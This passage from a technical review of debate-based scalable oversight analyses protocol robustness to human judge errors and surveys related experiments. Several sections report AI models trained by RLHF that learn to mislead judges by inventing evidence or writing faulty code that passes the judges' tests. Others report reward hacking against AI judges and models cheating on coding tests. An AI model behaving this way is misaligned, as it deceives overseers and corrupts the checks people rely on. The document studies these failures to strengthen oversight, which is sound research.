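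Barnes raised a more basic objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the mathematics, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always avoid accepting them by rejecting every argument that might be one. Barnes wanted a way to distinguish them from long, honest arguments that need every step to be right. The stability requirement excludes those honest arguments too. Most true claims may also have a stable argument, and Barnes called for experiments on practical debate to find out whether they do.

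### How well a lie can hide

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same stable arguments in which Bob no longer estimates anything. It uses fractional block sensitivity to decide which arguments are too fragile and which sub-claim to debate next.

Suppose a rule *f* combines the answers *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ into a conclusion. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if we reversed all of them. The fractional block sensitivity of *f* at these answers is the largest total weight we can give to the sensitive blocks without putting more than 1 on any answer:

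maximise Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*,
where *w*(*B*) ≥ 0, and for each answer *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

These weights describe the best way to hide a lie. Suppose they add up to 50. If Alice picks a block at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and lies about every answer in it, her conclusion is false, but each answer is false with probability at most 1/50.

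Every problem of this kind, known as a linear program, has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives weights to the answers instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ *t*ᵢ over all answers *i*,
where *t*ᵢ ≥ 0, and in each sensitive block the weights add up to at least 1.

Bob can use the dual weights to decide where to look. If he picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight *t*ᵢ, and the weights sum to ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an answer from any given sensitive block, even if he doesn't know which block Alice lied about.

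In the earlier example of a majority of 99 papers, if 66 are marked "yes", at least 17 of these must be reversed to lose the majority, leaving 49. Bob can give each "yes" a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total works, which can be shown by giving equal weight to every set of 17 "yes" answers, so that the sets containing any one answer weigh 1 in total. Each set's weight counts towards 17 answers, so all the sets together also weigh 66/17.

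| Rule | Answers | Fewest changes that reverse the result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 66 yes | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 yes | 1 | 50 |
| All *n* must be yes | All yes | 1 | *n* |
| All *n* must be yes | One no | 1 | 1 |
| At least 950 of 1,000 | All yes | 51 | 1,000/51, or about 19.6 |

The two rows for the "all must be yes" rule show that sensitivity depends on what Alice is trying to prove. To show that a contract is fit to sign, she needs 1,000 good answers, any of which could be the false one. To show that it is unfit, she names one bad passage, so Bob knows which answer to check.

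An ε-robust rule has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε. If the rule uses ℓ answers and changing at most εℓ of them never changes its result, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ answers. If we give each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ), each block weighs more than 1, and the total weight of all the answers is ℓ/(εℓ) = 1/ε.

Low sensitivity makes lies hard to hide, but it doesn't guarantee that a rule tolerates wrong answers. Suppose a claim requires English law to govern a contract and also requires a "yes" from a majority of 99 papers, of which 66 are "yes". One wrong answer about the governing law reverses the conclusion, so the rule doesn't tolerate even 1% of answers being wrong. Its sensitivity is still only 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9, because Bob can put a weight of 1 on the question about the law and check it about a fifth of the time.

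The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ. The two protocols therefore accept the same kinds of argument.

### One round of the debate

The parties agree in advance on a limit ρ, the number of levels *d*, and the rules that Alice may use to combine sub-claims. Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that has written a social-science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. People would accept this if most of the correct papers in the field supported it. Each level of the debate then goes as follows:

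1. Alice lists sub-claims, such as "this paper is correct and supports the assumption", and marks each one true or false. Her marks have to lead to the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the rule at her marks. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random using the dual weights, and Alice has to defend her mark for it at the next level.

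After *d* levels, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

With a limit of 4, the smallest majority Alice can defend among 99 papers is 66. If she marks only 50 as supporting the assumption, Bob shows that one mistake would overturn her conclusion, and she loses even if all 50 marks are correct. If she marks 66, Bob picks one of them at random, and they debate whether that paper is sound at the next level.

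People also have to recognise whether a list of sub-claims would settle the main claim. Li and colleagues assume this is easy, and let the rule reject any list for which it isn't. Without this check, Alice could prove a false claim with sub-claims that are all true but irrelevant.

Now suppose Alice is defending a false claim, and her marks pass both checks. Let *B* be the set of sub-claims she has marked wrongly. It can't be empty, because correct marks would have led to the right answer. Correcting all the marks in *B* would change her conclusion, so *B* is a sensitive block. Its dual weights therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The chance that Bob picks a sub-claim in *B* is

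Σ *t*ᵢ over *B*, divided by Σ *t*ᵢ over all sub-claims ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level, where the same argument applies. After *d* levels, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending a false claim is at least ρ^(−*d*). If the person at the end answers correctly, she loses.

Under the same assumption, a truthful Alice always wins as long as she can find an argument within the limit. Each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to a particular Alice, and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

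The verifier usually fails to catch a liar in a single run, so it repeats the debate. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the chance of catching her is at least 1/1,024 per run, and about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. At ten minutes an answer, those runs take 511 hours of human time. That is a lot, but far less than it would take to check a complete tree with 99 sub-claims at every step, which would contain 9.5 billion final questions.

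Alice gains nothing by cutting a fragile argument into small steps. She could split 1,000 passages in half, then split each half again, and so on for ten levels, claiming each time that both halves are sound. Each step has a sensitivity of 2, but the sensitivities multiply over ten levels to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about the same as the 1,000 for checking all the passages in one step. The obfuscated arguments from formal logic have this structure. A sensitivity limit of 2 would allow them, but the verifier would need enough runs to search the whole tree.

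Stacked majority votes lose their advantage in the same way. A majority of three correct answers has a sensitivity of 3/2, so ten levels have a sensitivity of (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58. The inverse of that is 1.7%, and errors in that share of the answers, if well placed, are enough to overturn the ten-level tree of majorities described earlier.

### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats people as a black box can do much better. Suppose every step in Alice's argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, all the final questions are different, and the initial answers make her claim true. Using the weights *w* at every level, we can randomly choose a set of final answers to reverse so that the claim becomes false, while each answer changes with probability at most ρ^(−*d*).

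If a checker asks *m* of the final questions, the chance that at least one of their answers has changed is at most *m*ρ^(−*d*). If none has changed and Alice behaves as she did when the claim was true, the checker has the same evidence as before and gives the same verdict, although the claim is now false. A checker that is right at least 95% of the time in both cases therefore has to ask at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* questions. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 922, compared with about 3,070 in the protocol.

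This bound counts Bob's questions to the oracle together with the verifier's, so people may not have to answer all 922. If Bob can search the entire tree, he can find the false answer and name it. People then answer only one question, as in doubly-efficient debate.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered debaters with unlimited computing power. They proved that, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the verifier needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. For the five-level tree of 99-way majorities, their method takes about 40 bits, most of which give the location that Bob names. They also proved that the verifier has to read at least log *n* bits if the result depends on the whole input. A verifier that reads ten bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach at most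 about 1,000 different positions.

If Bob can predict human answers but can't search billions of them, a possible compromise is to let him practise against a copy of Alice a few thousand times and show people only a run he expects to win. People would then answer only one question, but Bob would again be able to choose which one. If Alice were truthful, he would look for a run that ends at a question people get wrong.

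### When people get the last answer wrong

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate. Suppose people always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Bob could predict their biased answers and use them as his estimates. But Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could word them to make people's answers contradict one another. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and replied that it can make M itself unsafe, before the debate adds any errors.

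The protocol by Li and colleagues is simple enough that we can calculate how much error it tolerates. Their proof treats the final human answer as the truth. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, drops this assumption.

Let δ be the largest probability, over all the trees of sub-claims and marks that Alice may propose, that a run ends at a question people get wrong. A truthful Alice loses a run only if it ends at such a question, so

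P[a truthful Alice loses] ≤ δ.

A lying Alice ends up defending a false answer, or loses earlier, with a probability of at least ρ^(−*d*). People fail to catch her at the end only if they are wrong about the last question, so

P[a lying Alice loses] ≥ ρ^(−*d*) − δ.

Repeating the debate is guaranteed to separate the two only if the liar loses more often. This requires δ < ρ^(−*d*) − δ, or

δ < ½ · ρ^(−*d*).

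For example, suppose a debate has one level, and Alice marks 66 of 99 papers as supporting her claim. If only 49 really do, 17 of her marks are false, and checking one of them at random catches her 26% of the time. If people wrongly agree with five of the false marks, her chance of being caught falls to 18%. A truthful Alice with 66 supporting papers loses 8% of the time if people wrongly reject five of them. The verifier can still tell these two apart by repeating the debate. But if people are wrong about nine papers in each case, the liar loses 12% of the time and the truthful Alice 14%.

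The limit on δ falls quickly with the number of levels:

| Sensitivity limit ρ | Levels *d* | Runs that catch a liar with 95% probability if people never err | Limit on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 191 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 3,067 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 10 | 3.1 million | 0.00005% |

If people never make mistakes, a truthful Alice never loses, so the verifier can reject her claim the first time she does. This rule fails when people are sometimes wrong. Suppose δ is 0.02%, well within the limit for ρ = 4 and *d* = 5. Over 3,067 runs, a truthful Alice could lose at least once with a probability of 46%. Adding more runs to be surer of catching a liar would raise that probability.

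The verifier therefore has to count the losses. With the same δ, a truthful Alice loses at most 0.02% of runs and a lying Alice at least 0.078%. In 16,000 runs, that is about 3 losses if she is truthful and 12 if she is lying. If the verifier accepts the claim when Alice loses at most six runs, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 5% whether or not she is truthful. This takes about five times as many human answers as when people never err. If δ is 0.04%, the two rates are so close that the verifier needs about 170,000 runs.

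The calculation also assumes that Bob picks sub-claims at random, but in the protocol by Li and colleagues he makes the draw himself. This can't hurt a truthful Alice if people are always right, because she wins wherever the debate ends. But if people are sometimes wrong, a dishonest Bob can ignore the weights and steer the debate to a question they misjudge. The verifier could prevent this by making the draw instead. Bob's weights depend only on the rule and Alice's marks, so the verifier can calculate them, given enough computing time.

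Alice can avoid some losses by marking each final question with the answer she expects people to give, even when it is wrong. As long as δ is below ρ^(−*d*), people's mistakes can't change the conclusion of an argument that is within the sensitivity limit. If they could, the proof above, with people's answers in place of the true ones, would show that runs end at those mistakes with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). If Alice predicted people's answers perfectly, she would therefore never lose at the final question, and the limit on δ would double to ρ^(−*d*).

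But people's mistakes also make a true claim look more fragile. If Alice has 66 supporting papers and expects people to reject five of them, she can mark only 61. The sensitivity then rises from 3.9 to 61/12, or about 5.1, which is over the limit of 4, so Bob can object. Alice would need 71 supporting papers to stay within the limit.

Even the doubled limit is only about 0.1% for five levels with ρ = 4. If the debates ended at ordinary questions and lawyers got 1% of those wrong, δ would be ten times too large. In practice δ could be far larger, because Alice writes the sub-claims and can steer the debate towards questions that people misjudge.

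Low sensitivity can even guarantee that a systematic error changes the outcome. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that the original contract is unfit to sign because of the comma in passage 612. Her argument has the lowest possible sensitivity, 1, so Bob has to pick passage 612 in every run. The lawyers miss the comma every time, so Alice loses every debate.

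## What is known about how human judges err

The protocols described so far tolerate very different amounts of human error. A majority vote with a clear margin can still give the right result when people answer 30% of its questions wrongly, while the five-level debate by Li and colleagues requires people to be wrong in fewer than 0.05% of runs. There is little data on whether human judges stay within these limits. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of human judgements "strikingly under-examined", although AI training depends on them at every stage.

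In the experiments below, people were wrong 26% to 58% of the time on hard questions that researchers had picked. Everyday error rates are probably lower. But a protocol can fail even at a low error rate if the errors cluster on the same questions, if different judges make the same ones, or if an AI system can find them.

### Research that increases trust in a wrong answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

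The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so a participant who accepted every answer without doing any research would have done slightly better than either group.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. The list of suggestions may have been too weak to counteract it. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

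In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who also read arguments for both options reached 73%.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's transcripts. On the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and those who sent none did best. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

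This strategy can produce a good score without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to half of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 70% of which are right. The person scores 85% without ever working out whether an unfamiliar answer is right. If the model also answers the first half correctly, the person adds nothing to its score. The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since easier questions would also lead to shorter conversations. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories, where prior knowledge didn't help.

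A judge can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, provides five collections of worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors. One collection includes arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about what its flaw is. A judge who reasons like this would look accurate on that test but might fail the next one. The paper tests AI models rather than people, but researchers could use its collections to check whether human judges find the real flaw.

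### What a debate changes

Debate can correct some of these errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements about a detail of the topic.

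Participants picked the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, participants could question a single AI system that argued for one statement, a setup known as consultancy. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so consultancy didn't help.

In one study, people were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. That is a poor estimate of their usual error rate, because the study deliberately included many people with false beliefs. Judgements made with high confidence were more accurate, but not accurate enough for a small ε. Participants rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for 28% of judgements, and a quarter of those were wrong.

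Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold false beliefs, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

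In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once there was a critic. Even the successful judges' accuracy was within three percentage points of their critics'. They probably adopted many of the critics' mistakes, so a critic and a judge who agree don't count as two independent checks.

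### The same questions mislead different judges

Adding judges to a panel removes errors that vary from person to person, but not errors caused by the question itself. Recchia and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two in their main experiment, measuring on a logarithmic scale how much probability participants gave to the right answer. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so questions accounted for nearly nine times as much variance. Part of the variation between questions probably arose because GPT-4 gave every participant the same wrong answer to the same twelve questions. An AI system that many people consult would have the same effect outside the laboratory.

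*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence. Ten computing and engineering students judged whether AI-written programs were correct. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the truth but at 0.63 with one another. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students would have been 0.49², or 0.24. They seem to have shared many of their mistakes, perhaps because they tested programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

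Carro and colleagues had people vote in small groups after a debate. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. The study spread its participants over 100 detailed questions, which left too few people per question to show which questions mislead nearly everyone.

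Enlarging a panel of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from three to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy. When the copies discussed their verdicts, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's verdict more often than those in a wrong minority. But in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, 27.8% of the wrong minority judges changed their verdicts, compared with 11.1% of the correct ones. However, the researchers had planted the false beliefs, which may be easier to correct than errors a model learned in training.

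AI judges with much lower error rates can also make clustered errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked individual elements of 180 answers and misjudged 4.7% of those elements. Its errors tended to be wrong acceptances, and they clustered by question.

### Errors that grow during training

Nobody had trained the AI system in these experiments to get past the judge, but Wen and colleagues trained theirs to do so using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would approve. In one of their tests, 35 people read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

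These judges were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained. After it was trained with a reward that imitated human judgements on this task, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model's accuracy had barely improved, but judges accepted its wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. It had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

For programming, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% before the model was trained to 45.7% afterwards. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the judges thought of, partly because the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The models were also small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so the figures may not hold for current systems. But the increase is direct evidence that an error rate measured before training can greatly underestimate the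 rate afterwards.

AI judges show the same effect more strongly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered grade-school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou then gave the wrong answers to a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 581 of them (55%), whereas it would have accepted about 497 if the models had erred independently. Shared errors made the panel worse, but the larger problem was that each model alone accepted 57% to 92% of the wrong answers.

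When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%. This works if the judge can solve the problem alone. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues also committed to an estimate first, but on average they gave the right option only about a 53% chance, so they had little to compare GPT-4's answer with.

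In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can stop errors from growing. They trained a Gemini model on harder maths problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate during training. The reward averaged eight separate verdicts, which would have smoothed out random errors, so the model must have been exploiting systematic ones.

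With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best score was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. But the researchers first had to limit the length of the critic's comments, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Without a limit, the critic, who plays Bob's role, learned to write more and more and won almost every debate, even against a truthful Alice.

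The studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | Judges | Do errors cluster by question? | Do judges share errors? | Do errors grow when an AI trains against the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation Bias* | People | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| *FindTheFlaws* | AI models | Not measured, but the data would allow it | Not measured | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models | Too few people per question to tell | Suggested by panels of one AI model | Not tested |
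| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Not measured | Judges largely follow the critic | Not tested |
| *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* | One AI model | Yes | Not measured | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | People | Not measured | Yes, for programming | Yes |
| Zhou | AI models | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | One AI model | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, but more slowly with a critic |

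### Work without an answer key

In all these studies, the researchers could count errors because they knew the right answers. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI consider work for which nobody knows the right answers. They imagine AI systems doing much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. Someone then has to combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk.

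Safety research involves what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. A reviewer may have to decide, for example, whether an experiment on one model is evidence about a different one. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but human judgement on others is systematically flawed. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in a light-carrying ether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on such corrections, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

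They expect AI systems to make this worse, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some may be mistakes no human researcher would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. The research papers may also share assumptions and methods, in which case many can be wrong for the same reason.

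For a small ε, the shared assumptions may be the worst of these problems. Suppose M reaches the right verdict if reviewers misjudge at most three of ten papers, and they misjudge each paper 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, M fails about once in 1,000 cases. If all ten papers rest on one assumption, which reviewers wrongly accept 5% of the time, M fails in 5% of cases. The average error rate is the same in both scenarios, but ε-robustness only helps if the errors stay within the limit in each run.

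Splitting a fuzzy question into smaller ones may not produce a small ε either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be judgement calls on which experts disagree. It may then be unclear what the ideal oracle H\* should answer, in which case there is no definite error rate to bound. They still consider splitting useful if people find the smaller questions easier to judge.

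This is an argument about future research, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues give examples from current models, including cheating on coding tests, but acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The experiments above support two of the argument's premises, that training can concentrate errors where judges miss them and that judges share errors, but they used questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the argument more directly on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or on finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data.

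### Measuring ε without the right answers

In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally when many questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that we can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time. If we also know the question distribution μ, we can sample ordinary answers and count how many the experts overturn.

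Suppose people are wrong at a rate ε. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − ε)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/ε, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If an audit of *n* answers finds no errors, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

ε ≤ 3/*n*.

Showing that the error rate ε is at most 1% takes 300 audited answers with no errors, and showing that it is at most 0.05% takes 6,000. If three experts each spend an hour on every answer, auditing 300 answers takes 900 hours and auditing 6,000 takes 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person.

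If one of the *n* answers is wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so establishing a 1% limit takes 474 audits. People who are wrong 0.5% of the time are well within that limit, but they would get through 300 audits without an error only 22% of the time. Developers would therefore need to plan for more audits than the simple formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 300 answers include ten from each of 30 contracts, and lawyers tend to be right or wrong about a whole contract. In the extreme case, the audit contains only 30 independent observations, and a clean result shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. Taking one answer from each of 300 contracts would be better.

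The experts also make mistakes. If they notice only half of the errors, a clean audit of 300 answers supports a limit of 2%, not 1%. If they miss the comma in passage 612 as the other lawyers do, no number of audits will reveal that error. Developers could mix in answers with known errors to see how many the experts catch, but this measures only how well they find the kinds of error that somebody already knows about.

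Boredom may make experts miss more errors. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, notes that people struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine. At an error rate of 0.05%, an audit of 6,000 answers would contain about three errors, and an auditor who missed all three would report none.

Some questions may have no settled answer. Experts marked 2,432 of the 2,653 items in *FindTheFlaws* as reliable, leaving out 8%. In the collection of difficult medical questions, they left out 30%. If 8% of the answers in an audit are open to dispute, how to count them matters far more than whether the remaining error rate is 1% or 0.05%.

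### Why an early audit says little about later questions

If an audit of 300 ordinary questions finds no human errors, people could still be wrong about 1% of such questions. If trained debaters make the questions people get wrong 50 times as common, people could be wrong in half of the debates, even though the audit was accurate.

Training can also produce questions that the audit could not have included. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programming problems were of the same kind before and after training, but the judges saw different programs. An audit using the programs from before training could not have tested whether the judges would notice the flaws in the later ones.

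Developers therefore have to audit the questions that the trained debaters raise, and repeat the audit as training continues. Suppose they audit 20 versions of the debaters and want at most a 5% chance overall of certifying any version as having a judge error rate below 1% when it doesn't. Each audit then needs about 600 answers with no errors, instead of the 300 needed for a single audit, for a total of 12,000. Even then, if a debater uses a trick in only one debate in 1,000, an audit of 600 answers has a 55% chance of missing it.

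Developers also have to keep the audit results out of training. Zhou's experiments used a set of correct answers that the judge never saw and that never affected the model's reward. If developers rewarded the debaters for passing the audit, the debaters could learn to exploit the experts' errors too.

In the debate by Li and colleagues, the limit of 0.05% applies to each argument that Alice might propose, including the one on which people do worst, so an average over many debates is not enough. To check one argument, auditors would need 6,000 runs of the debate about that argument alone, all without an error. That is about twice as many runs as the debate itself needs when people never err.

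### Setting ε by what it costs

Irving's other suggestion to Wei Dai was to choose ε, the share of human answers that Bob may overrule in Irving's protocol, without measuring people's errors. Developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. This would give them as much protection as possible while still allowing that work to progress. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing", but he expects to have to set several safety parameters this way.

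In the earlier example with ten records, a claim passes only if at least six count in its favour. If ε is 20%, people may miss two records and Bob may overrule two more, which leaves six, so a claim that all ten support still passes. If ε is 30%, people may miss three and Bob may overrule three, which leaves only four, so the same claim can fail. A developer following Irving's advice might therefore choose 20%.

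This choice doesn't make people more accurate. Suppose only five of ten records support the claim, but people wrongly count eight. Bob removes two, six are left, and the false claim passes. Three errors in ten is not far from the 26% error rate that Recchia and colleagues observed.

On fuzzy tasks, developers may also struggle to tell when progress has stopped. If fewer claims pass after an increase in ε, Bob may be blocking true claims or catching more false ones. To find out which, developers would again need to know the right answers.
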